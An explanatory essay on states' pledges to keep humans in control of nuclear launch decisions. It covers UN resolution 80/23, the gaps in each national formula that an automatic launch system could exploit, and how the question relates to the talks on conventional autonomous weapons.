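China had called for human control of weapons before. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) traces these calls back to a paper that China submitted to a UN weapons conference in December 2021. In it, China said that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that people should be able to suspend them at any time, but it did not specify which systems were relevant or say that they included nuclear weapons.

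American officials wanted China to be more explicit. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that by the summer of 2024, the White House had disclosed that China was refusing to commit to keeping nuclear decisions under human control. Experts told the outlet that Beijing had signalled its general position at the UN but avoided direct official statements.

Chinese officials have not clearly explained in public why they held back, but the record suggests several possible reasons. One is secrecy. Saalman finds that China's official documents on its nuclear forces give principles but few operational details, and McGuire says that Chinese officials are rarely willing to discuss nuclear policy. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence noted in 2021 that China had resisted a regular strategic dialogue with the United States for nearly a decade. The forum may have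 mattered too, since Saalman describes the REAIM summits as Western-driven even when South Korea was a host. The wording may also have been a problem, because a promise about everything critical to "informing and executing" a decision would cover warning sensors and communications, which China was modernising and had said little about.

Vaddi says the American effort took about two years. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in May 2024, and Saalman sees the eventual sentence as a result of those talks. Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office.

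In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use ...". The sentence in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, differs only in using "stressed" instead of "affirmed". Vaddi considers this a win by the standards of US-China arms control, where getting the same sentence into two readouts is unusual, but he would not call it an agreement. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) notes that China had never said this before, and that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it an important first step.

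The White House account added that both leaders had stressed the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". China's ministry left that out of its account, although China had used the same phrase in a 2021 paper. The sentence on nuclear decisions is therefore the only one about military uses of AI that appears in both accounts.

China turned down the long formula in Seoul two months before it accepted the short one in Lima. The narrower wording probably helped. The setting may have helped too, because Xi was making a joint statement with an American president instead of signing a text that others had drafted. The wording and the setting changed together, so the record cannot show which mattered more.

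### What governments have said since

A year after Lima, China returned to more general language. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, it said that people must bear "the ultimate responsibility" and keep control of "all relevant weapons systems" to prevent unauthorised action. Saalman points out that this is closer to the 2021 wording than to the Lima sentence. The passage does not withdraw what Xi had affirmed, but it does not mention a specifically nuclear commitment.

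The change of president left some doubt about US policy, because the Trump administration released no new nuclear posture review in 2025. General Anthony Cotton, who commanded the nuclear forces, repeated the 2022 sentence to Congress that March. The administration itself confirmed the policy in May 2026, in its national report to that year's NPT review. It promised to retain a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or stop nuclear use, but omitted the 2022 sentence's words "all actions critical to". The Arms Control Association treats the new sentence as a reaffirmation, and the drafters may just have been shortening the old one.

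France recalled the 2022 joint commitment in its report. Russia's report, in an unofficial translation, says the country ensures "on an ongoing basis" that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the top military and political leaders. This is much more specific than Russia's earlier comment to the UN, in December 2024, which called human control over AI-equipped weapons an important constraint. Russia also opposed there including the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define it.

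Pakistan uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which Russia rejects. In its reply to the same UN resolution on military AI, Pakistan noted that some states had committed themselves to such control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and called this "a principle Pakistan supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse". In NPT language, "nuclear-weapon states" means the five that the treaty recognises, which do not include Pakistan. Pakistan therefore supports the principle but has not explicitly committed itself to it.

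In February 2026, India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". This was a change, since Saalman describes Indian envoys to the UN as having refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons together, and Depp found no Indian statement on the subject in early 2024. However, India had published a rule in 2003 that only a political council chaired by the prime minister may authorise nuclear use, which already implied a human decision.

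The most recent high-level statement came after President Trump met Xi in September 2026, when the Chinese government reported that "AI must be kept under human control". It does not mention nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks (2026) treats the line as echoing the Lima sentence, but quotes it only from the Chinese readout. The American passage the magazine quotes concerns a new dialogue on "super intelligence". The line is therefore weak evidence that Trump personally renewed what Biden had affirmed.

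| State | Key words | Date | Form | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions; shortened in 2026 | October 2022; May 2026 | Nuclear Posture Review; NPT national report | Arms Control Association |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" | 2026 | NPT national report | Arms Control Association |
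| China | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons"; humans take "ultimate responsibility" for military AI | November 2024; November 2025 | Readout of a leaders' meeting; white paper | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs; Saalman |
| United Kingdom | "human political control" at all times; also the joint formula below | June and July 2022 | Defence AI strategy; joint NPT working paper | Arms Control Association; France, the United Kingdom and the United States |
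| France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | July 2022; recalled in 2026 | Joint NPT working paper; NPT national report | France, the United Kingdom and the United States; Arms Control Association |
| India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | February 2026 | Speech by the foreign secretary | Arms Control Association |
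| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use; also endorsed the Seoul blueprint | September 2024; undated reply | Summit document; reply to a UN resolution | Arms Control Association |
| Israel | No known public statement | None | None | None |
| North Korea | No known public statement | None | None | None |

The Arms Control Association's list, last reviewed in July 2026, has no entry for Israel or North Korea. Depp had found nothing from Israel in March 2024 either. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so a promise about who controls them would amount to admitting that it does. North Korea has no such reason for silence. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command of those forces.

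### What each formula would still permit

Experts from the five NPT nuclear powers broadly agree on keeping "humans in the loop". For *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023), Saltini commissioned reviews of the debates in China, France, Russia and Britain, and held two workshops with specialists from all five states. She could not establish how far the specialists' interpretations of the concept overlapped. They all saw value in using AI for early warning and decision support, so they were not agreeing to keep AI out of the process.

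To see how the formulas differ, suppose a government rebuilt Perimeter without the officers in the bunker, so that once leaders had switched the system on, it would launch by itself when its conditions were met. The government would argue that it had kept its promise because humans made the decision when they set the conditions and switched the system on, and the machine merely carried it out.

That defence would work fairly well against the Lima sentence, which covers only one moment, "the decision to use nuclear weapons", and does not specify when it comes. Leaders controlled the decision if it was made when they activated the system, but nobody did if it was made hours later, when the machine established that its conditions were met. The sentence also leaves governments free to automate the work before and after the decision, such as identifying an attack, recommending a response and sending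 the order to the missiles.

The meaning of "control" is just as uncertain. Saalman reports that a US State Department advisory board opposed using the term for conventional weapons because it "implies a degree of direct supervision" up to the moment of impact. If American officials apply that meaning to nuclear decisions, human control would rule out leaving any of them to an unattended machine. China has never defined the term clearly, and its 2021 paper paired it with the power to suspend a weapon at any time. A system that people can interrupt would meet that standard even if it could launch without approval. The two governments could therefore have published the same words but meant different things.

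India's sentence is wider in one respect, because "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" could include raising alert levels or choosing targets, as well as launching. It has the same weakness on timing, and so does the wording that the American commission recommended in 2021, because a leader can authorise a launch in advance. The commission added that an autonomous system must not make the decision to authorise, but a government could reply that its machine only acted on an authorisation a leader had already given.

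An automatic launch system would satisfy China's white paper even more easily. Humans would still be responsible, because the leaders who activated the system would answer for whatever it did. Its launch would not be an "unauthorized" action if they had approved the conditions for it. The white paper's demand for human control would be harder to meet, but it covers only "relevant" weapons systems, and China has not said which those are.

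Russia's phrase describes Perimeter with its crew quite well, since the officers' choice would have been decisive. It might also describe Perimeter without a crew, because nothing could launch until the leadership had switched the system on. A person can have a "decisive role" without making the final decision, and "the field of nuclear weapons" could cover almost any point at which a person takes part. Oversight may mean only watching and being able to intervene. The words "on an ongoing basis" count against applying the phrase to a system without a crew, as they suggest that people stay involved after activation. But the sentence describes Russia's current practice and, unlike the Western pledge, does not commit it to any future conduct.

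The joint formula of the three Western states is much harder to evade. It requires human control and involvement in execution, and the machine would execute the launch even if switching the system on counts as the decision. The machine would also determine on its own that explosions had occurred and that the leaders were out of contact, and those findings are surely critical to informing a launch. The government could claim that its engineers were "involved" because they had designed the system, but any automated launch system would comply with the formula on that reading.

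The American wording also rules out that claim. A human "in the loop", in the Pentagon's sense, has to authorise the particular target, so designing the system or holding a veto over it would not be enough. The wording's weak point is its reference to the president's decisions. An automatic system would matter most when the president was dead or out of contact, and a lawyer could argue that there would then be no presidential decision to inform or execute. The argument would have to overcome the rule that only a president can order nuclear use, though governments have made exceptions to that rule through pre-delegation. The 2026 sentence has a second weakness because it omits "all actions critical to", so a single human somewhere in the process might be enough.

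Britain's own phrase requires "human political control" "at all times", including after an attack has killed the prime minister and a submarine commander opens the letter of last resort. The only control left then is what the prime minister wrote beforehand. The phrase must therefore cover instructions given in advance, or Britain's existing arrangements would break it. But an automatic system also follows instructions given in advance, so the phrase alone does not rule one out. The joint formula, which Britain signed too, also requires a human to be involved in carrying out the instructions.

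Pakistan's use of the word "meaningful" is meant to exclude control that exists only on paper, and a leader's control could hardly be called meaningful if it ended hours before the launch. But there is no agreed test for what counts as meaningful. The Seoul blueprint, which Pakistan supports, therefore gives a clearer standard than Pakistan's own statement, although it only describes human control as crucial and does not commit signatories to a particular arrangement.

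Some of the newer statements, including the line in the Chinese readout of September 2026 and the Biden framework of 2024, apply only to AI. They would not cover an automatic trigger like Perimeter's, which did not need AI. The earlier pledges by the three Western states and the Lima sentence would cover it, because they require a human without specifying what kind of machine might replace one.

The Western formula is strong because it is broad, but its breadth also makes it hard to keep. Infrared satellites already detect missiles with no human action, so "involvement" in informing a decision can only mean that people check what the sensors report. Software that discards false missile tracks makes even this check harder, because the warning teams may never see the tracks it discards. If it discards the track of a real missile, it has performed an action critical to informing the president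 without any human involvement.

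## How binding are these statements?

No treaty requires a nuclear-armed state to keep a human in its launch decisions. The pledges are statements of policy, which a government can change. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt resolution 80/23, which demands human control over nuclear command systems. None of the seven nuclear-armed states that have endorsed human control voted for the resolution.

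The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents. Six have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three are Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

### What resolution 80/23 asks for

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) first "demands" human control and oversight over NC3, whether or not the systems use AI. It then urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" two requirements: command systems that contain AI must stay under human control, and they must "not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks these states to tell relevant forums, voluntarily and without prejudice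 to national security, how they carry out the policies. The rest of the text calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures (voluntary steps that lower the risk of misreading between rivals), and puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session. This guarantees only a place in the debate, since any further resolution would need sponsors and another vote.

The resolution is not legally binding, although it uses the word "demands". Mexico, which introduced the resolution, stressed that it created no new mechanism and had no budgetary cost, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

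In one respect the Assembly's demand goes further than any national pledge, because it covers all of NC3, including sensors and radio links, and not just particular decisions or actions. But it is less exact about the launch itself. A government that rebuilt Perimeter without its bunker crew could still claim that its leaders, not the machine, had initiated the decision. If the system contained no AI, the rule against initiating decisions would not apply to it. The Assembly also addressed its request for published policies to "nuclear-weapon States", a term that, as the NPT defines it, excludes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

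### Why the nuclear-armed states did not vote for it

France explained the Western votes on 31 October 2025, after the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, had approved the draft. In the *Explanation of vote* (2025), Britain, France and the United States object that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and repeat in full their 2022 promise of human control. The second Trump administration has therefore endorsed both the full wording and the shorter version that appears in its 2026 report.

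The complaint about benefits has some basis, since the resolution mentions opportunities for AI in disarmament but not in detecting false alarms. Yet other governments made much the same complaint without voting against it. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records that Australia wanted more balance and Switzerland thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Both voted in favour, while Japan abstained. In the same debate, Egypt complained that the sponsors had already given up much of the draft's ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states had still refused to support it.

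The separate votes on single paragraphs suggest that the opponents objected more to a continuing UN discussion of their command systems than to the principle of human control. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) shows that the United States, Britain, France and Russia asked for votes on the resolution or parts of it. One of the two paragraphs put to a separate vote lists the technical weaknesses of AI, such as hallucinations and vulnerability to intrusion, and the other puts the subject on the 2026 agenda. In the plenary's separate vote on the agenda item, eight states voted against it. No state requested a separate vote on the demand for human control.

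The United States also voted against a resolution on military AI that went beyond nuclear weapons, which Britain and France did not oppose. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's warning that the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" for the technology.

Russia gave the fullest argument. Its delegate told the committee that the nuclear uses of AI belong in wider talks on strategic stability, mainly among states with nuclear weapons. He also called the resolution premature because governments have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so any declaration could be interpreted in different ways. His point about definitions is good, but it applies equally to Russia's own statement, a few months later, that human judgement plays "a decisive role".

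India made a milder version of the same argument. It said that states lack a common understanding of concepts involved in AI in NC3, that AI might improve NC3, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. RSIS, a Singapore research institute, reports that China's reasons resembled those of the states that voted against. It says Pakistan thought the text ignored nuclear risks from AI outside NC3 and differences in how states manage their command systems and what they disclose.

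Israel and North Korea are not on Reaching Critical Will's list of states that explained their votes. They are also the only nuclear-armed states with no known statement on human control, so outsiders can only guess why they opposed the text.

### The conferences of 2026

The NPT review conference could have turned the national statements into an agreed one, but it ended in May 2026 without a consensus document, the third failure in a row. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, says that the five recognised nuclear powers had forced out every passage committing them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The last draft called on them only to hold "constructive dialogue on the basis of mutual respect". Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, campaigns for disarmament, but the removals he describes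 are consistent with the five states' votes at the UN.

The conference did not agree on a document, so the statements about human control that the United States, France and Russia made in their reports to it remained national policy. Russia's statement is somewhat firmer than its best-known sentence suggests. Kimball quotes the next line, which calls the approach "an immutable constant" against the backdrop of technological progress. That comes close to a promise about the future, though Russia made it unilaterally and can interpret it without consulting anyone else.

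In October 2026 the First Committee approved a Japanese-led resolution that noted the failure and called on nuclear-weapon states to "fully implement their obligations" on disarmament negotiations. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* reports 150 votes in favour. China, Russia and North Korea voted against, and the United States and France abstained.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, joined by states that reject nuclear weapons, has been in force since January 2021. At a conference on 4 December 2026, its 75 parties called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons and warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could raise the risks. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use*. A treaty binds only the states that join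 it, so the call places no obligation on any nuclear-armed state.

Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced the absent powers. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had widened compensation for people harmed by its own tests. Even if the conference prompted both steps, they dealt with past harm and required no change to either country's nuclear force, so they are weak evidence that the same pressure could change how a government plans to launch nuclear weapons.

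Talks among the nuclear powers have centred on the size of arsenals. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. That month, SpaceWar reported, a senior American official called talks among the five NPT powers the "next logical, natural step", while China rejected three-way talks with the United States and Russia as unfair. Trump later brought up with Xi the idea of capping all three countries' warheads and said he got a very positive response, according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). A cap would limit the number of warheads but would not settle who or what could launch them. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice or enforce it.

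### What national law adds

Congress has put a version of the principle into American law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

Congress uses a statement of policy like this to tell officials what it wants. The quoted words create no offence, withhold no money and assign nobody to check compliance. "Should" is also weaker than "shall". If the Pentagon began work on an AI system that could launch nuclear weapons without a human act, members of Congress could cite the section in a hearing or when they set the budget, but the section itself would not stop the work. The section also does not cover a launch system built without AI.

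The section is harder to undo than the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, because repealing a statute takes another act of Congress, while a president can replace a posture review without anyone's approval. The posture review, however, has the stronger wording ("in all cases", "all actions critical").

In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred federal spending on the use of an autonomous weapon system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a nuclear launch, without meaningful human control. A funding ban constrains officials in a way that a policy statement does not, because it is illegal for them to spend money on something Congress has barred them from funding. The bill had not passed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

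North Korea's 2022 law instead provides for an automatic strike. India's 2003 rule that only a political council may authorise nuclear use is published doctrine, which a later government could revise. The rule specifies who may give the order, but not whether a machine may carry out an order given in advance.

### Can a norm hold without a treaty?

RSIS argues that resolution 80/23 matters even though it is not binding, because it sets expectations about responsible conduct and gives later negotiations a reference point. On this view, a principle that governments repeat often enough becomes hard for them to abandon, even if none has signed it.

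India's behaviour supports this argument. Its envoys had long avoided discussing AI and nuclear weapons together. Then, on 3 November 2025, India explained its abstention on Mexico's resolution by telling the First Committee that humans would take decisions to use nuclear weapons. Its foreign secretary made a similar statement in Geneva three months later. The three Western states also restated their pledge while voting against the resolution. The resolution therefore led four nuclear-armed governments to put the principle on the record, even though none of them voted for it.

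RSIS also sees the opposition as a sign that non-binding resolutions carry weight, because the nuclear powers would not otherwise have opposed this one. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, similarly concludes that these states wanted to avoid future commitments that could constrain their strategy. This is plausible but hard to test, because the governments would have voted the same way if they just disliked outsiders discussing their command systems, which is close to the reason Russia gave.

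Kimball takes the opposite view and calls changeable national policies and executive orders "inadequate". He wants national legislation and new international agreements, and some of his proposals are specific enough for an engineer to apply. For example, he says that AI that helps with early warning should have no physical connection to launch authority, and that software should not choose targets for nuclear war plans. The term "human control" is much less specific. Switzerland voted for resolution 80/23 but said the text did not address what ensuring human control specifically involves for nuclear weapons. Until governments agree on what it involves, a government could automate its launch and still claim to be keeping its pledge.

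A norm also depends on governments continuing to repeat it, and some of the initiatives through which they did so are losing support. Kimball says that American efforts to advance the 2023 declaration on military AI have stalled under Trump, and that the REAIM summits, which produced the Seoul blueprint, lack American, Russian and Chinese backing.

Nuclear testing offers a useful comparison. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 187 signatories but has never entered into force, because several states that must ratify it have not. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, still credit it with making tests taboo. The last nuclear test explosion was North Korea's, in 2017. In autumn 2025, Trump ordered the Pentagon to resume testing on an "equal basis" with China and Russia. The United States cast the only vote against that year's resolution supporting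 the treaty, and Russia said it would test if the United States did.

The norm against nuclear testing restrained nearly every nuclear power for decades without a binding treaty in force, yet one president could put it in doubt with a single instruction. That norm also has a written text that defines what states may not do and a worldwide network of sensors that can detect an explosion. The norm of human control over nuclear launch has no comparable text or network.

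Binding treaties can fail too. New START has expired, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland began withdrawing from the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. But those five governments had to start a formal process, and they defended their decision to other states. A government can drop a policy of human control without telling anyone, or keep repeating the pledge after dropping the policy. The main benefit of a treaty on automated launch would be agreed definitions and a public procedure for leaving, more than any guarantee that states would stay.

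The existing norm probably has the most effect on a government that wants to announce an automatic launch system to deter an attack. That government would have to admit breaking its word or defend a strained reading of it. A government that built one in secret, as Soviet leaders built Perimeter, would have to do neither unless someone exposed the system.

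## How does nuclear launch differ from the autonomous weapons debate?

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most diplomacy about such weapons concerns conventional war, in which many armies make thousands of decisions to strike. Only nine governments have nuclear weapons, and none has decided to use them in war since 1945. The United States and Russia resist strict rules on human control of conventional weapons, yet say they keep humans in control of nuclear ones. These positions are less contradictory than they look, but some weapons belong to both debates, and the existing promises cover those weapons poorly.

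### The talks on autonomous weapons

The main forum for the autonomous weapons debate is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a new rule. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's coverage, notes that the convention has produced no new weapons law for 30 years.

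Supporters of a treaty have therefore gone to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Its disarmament committee approved a first resolution in November 2023. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Egypt's delegate said after the vote that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports that 152 states voted for that resolution in the full Assembly and 166 for its successor in 2024.

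Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the 2024 text. The American position then hardened, and in December 2025 the United States joined them in voting against, as did Israel and Burundi. The United Nations recorded 164 votes in favour, 46 more than for resolution 80/23 on nuclear command. In October 2026 the committee voted 163 to five to call for negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against.

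The chair of the CCW's group of government experts told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had finished three years of work on 4 September 2026 with a report that all the parties accepted. American and Russian diplomats had weakened the report at the last moment. According to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which cites the Washington Post, they removed a requirement that the weapons work predictably and reliably, a clause on ethics, and a provision that a person check certain targets identified by AI before a strike.

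The convention's review conference met in Geneva that November. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Brazil and six other states proposed opening negotiations, and Clubic's *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité* counts 95 parties in favour of a treaty. The United States wanted five years of work on non-binding guidelines. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), at about two in the morning on the last night the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

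The parties now have until 2028 to draw up an instrument by consensus. The experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Løvold, who campaigns for a treaty, blames both Washington and Moscow. Diplomats in the Guardian's account thought Russia had acted in bad faith but the Americans had looked for a compromise. Reports also conflict on France. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* lists it among the states demanding a strict timetable for binding rules, but Antena 3 puts it with Britain among those preferring a non-binding agreement. China was at least open to a new protocol.

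### What American policy requires

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and was last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials who worked on that update complained in War on the Rocks that people still misread the directive. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not prohibit autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop for the use of force at the tactical level.

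A commander can exercise that judgement before the weapon finds anything to attack, by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. The directive exempts some systems from this review, including supervised defences that protect ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks and do not select people as targets.

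The policy may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive. Xinhua's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026) reported in late September that the government had not yet published a new version. It adds that several provisions of the 2023 text resemble those cut from the UN document that month. A looser directive would not change the American nuclear promise, because that promise is in other documents.

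### The two fields side by side

| | Autonomous weapons | Nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|
| Who is involved | 128 parties to the CCW, and armed groups that can buy or build the weapons | Nine states |
| The decision | Whether to strike a target in a war already under way | Whether to start or join a nuclear war |
| Governing ideas | The law of war and the protection of civilians | Deterrence and crisis stability |
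| Tempo and number | Thousands of strikes, some within seconds of detection | Perhaps one decision ever, in minutes or, if forces survive, days |
| Who gains from autonomy | Forces that face jamming, lack people or want cheap mass | A state that fears losing its leaders before it can retaliate |
| Forums | CCW and General Assembly | NPT conferences, leaders' meetings and General Assembly |
| Human control | "Appropriate" judgement, often in advance | From control of "the decision" to a human at every critical step |

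The two fields differ most in the number of decisions, since a nuclear launch needs one person to decide once, while military targeting can require many thousands of decisions. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. According to Fakti.bg, American forces used Anthropic's AI to help find and strike nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. At that rate, an army that wants a person to examine every target needs a great many people or must accept very brief checks.

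Autonomy also offers more to conventional forces than to nuclear ones. Many drones in the Russia-Ukraine war carry software that takes over for the last 500 metres, so they can still hit their targets if jamming cuts off the operator. The Pentagon plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command working by October 2027. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), which means using cheap drones to destroy things that cost the enemy far more. An automatic nuclear launch system would add no weapons and save little money. Its main military benefit would be making retaliation more certain if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate.

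Under the law of war, attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not launch attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians. Someone must also be accountable for the result. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says in Clubic's article that nobody can hold a machine responsible for breaking the law. The nuclear field is more concerned with deterrence, which depends on the enemy expecting retaliation, and with crisis stability, which means that neither side feels pressed to strike first. A machine that behaved predictably and aimed only at missile silos could do well on the tests for conventional weapons and still start a nuclear war because of a false alarm.

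These concerns partly overlap. The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons also mentions the risks of an arms race, miscalculation and escalation, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

Key terms are loosely defined in both debates. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* calls autonomous weapons "already a reality", while experts cited by IBTimes UK see no evidence that anyone yet uses fully autonomous lethal weapons. The ICRC defines the term broadly enough to include landmines and ships' anti-missile guns. Governments are similarly vague about human control. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American phrase with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and all three leave open when the human has to act.

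### Why the same governments give two answers

The word "appropriate" lets a government require little human involvement in some cases and a great deal in others. For a gun that shoots down missiles, an officer who switches it on may be enough. For a nuclear launch, the American government requires a person at every critical step. The two policies are consistent if the need for a human increases with the harm a mistake could do and decreases with the harm a delay could do.

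Waiting can be fatal to a warship with a missile seconds away. According to a US military document quoted in Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах*, the speed of future combat may require fully autonomous systems. Life.ru is a Russian tabloid and a weak source, but the same argument underlies the directive's exemption for ship and base defences. A president under nuclear attack also has only minutes, but a country with submarines at sea can retaliate the next day. A state with more vulnerable nuclear forces is less able to wait, so the argument for keeping a human in the loop is weaker there.

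The harm differs even more. A drone that mistakes a bus for an army truck may kill dozens of people, and the commander can ground the rest of the fleet while engineers look for the fault. A mistaken nuclear launch could bring retaliation against the country that launched before anyone had found the fault. Governments therefore have a selfish reason to keep people in the nuclear decision, whereas the victims of a targeting error in conventional war are often civilians in another country.

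Leaders also give up less by accepting a human-in-the-loop rule for nuclear weapons than for other weapons. An autonomous weapon mainly replaces the judgement of junior officers and soldiers, to whom generals already leave most battlefield targets, whereas an automatic nuclear launch system would replace the leader's own judgement. When American officials first heard the proposal for a nuclear pledge, they found it odd that anyone would need to make one. A government can easily give up an option it does not want, so its acceptance of the nuclear rule is weak evidence that it would accept a rule restricting its drones.

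### Weapons that belong to both debates

Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that could carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. President Putin presented it in 2018 and announced in October 2025 that one had run on its reactor after leaving a submarine. Even at the 200 kilometres an hour reported by Russian media, a 10,000-kilometre voyage would take about two days. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so the torpedo would have to steer itself most of the way, and Moscow might be unable to recall it.

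Poseidon's ability to steer itself does not give it authority to launch. If a person orders the launch and chooses a port as the target, that person has decided as much as someone who launches a ballistic missile, which nobody can recall either. But Putin said in 2018 that the weapon could also attack aircraft carrier groups, which move. After a long voyage, Poseidon would have to find the group again and determine that it had the right ships, which would make it an autonomous weapon with a nuclear warhead.

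Looking only at the time of launch could also be misleading. Suppose Russia sent Poseidons to wait off an enemy coast in a crisis, programmed to detonate if they lost contact with Moscow. People would have launched every torpedo, yet the nuclear attack would start without any further human action. This would effectively be conditional automatic launch. No public evidence suggests that Russia plans to use Poseidon this way, but a rule that required only a human launch would allow it.

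North Korea may raise the same problem. In 2023 it announced tests of Haeil, an underwater drone it described as nuclear-capable. In November 2026 it boasted of an AI-enabled torpedo, though Hürriyet Daily News does not describe that weapon as nuclear.

Aircraft raise a related difficulty, because a bomber can take off long before anyone decides to use its weapons. The crew waits for an order and turns back if none comes. The US Air Force planned its new bomber, the B-21, so that it might one day fly without a crew. In 2016 the general in charge of the bomber force told Congress that he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions. Without a crew, whether people still made the decision to attack would depend largely on what the software did when the radio link failed. They would if it flew the bomber home, but not if it attacked without having received an order. Many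 conventional drones already finish an attack without a link.

The same aircraft could carry conventional bombs one day and nuclear bombs the next, so a rule about the type of aircraft would be too broad or too narrow. A better rule would apply to the mission and require a human order to release a nuclear weapon after take-off.

Automated missile defence is the easiest case as long as the interceptors are conventional, because firing one by mistake does not amount to a nuclear strike. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, says in Clubic's article that ships' anti-missile systems have operated on their own for decades, far from civilians and within the law. Automated defences still make mistakes. In 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British aircraft returning to base, killing both crew members.

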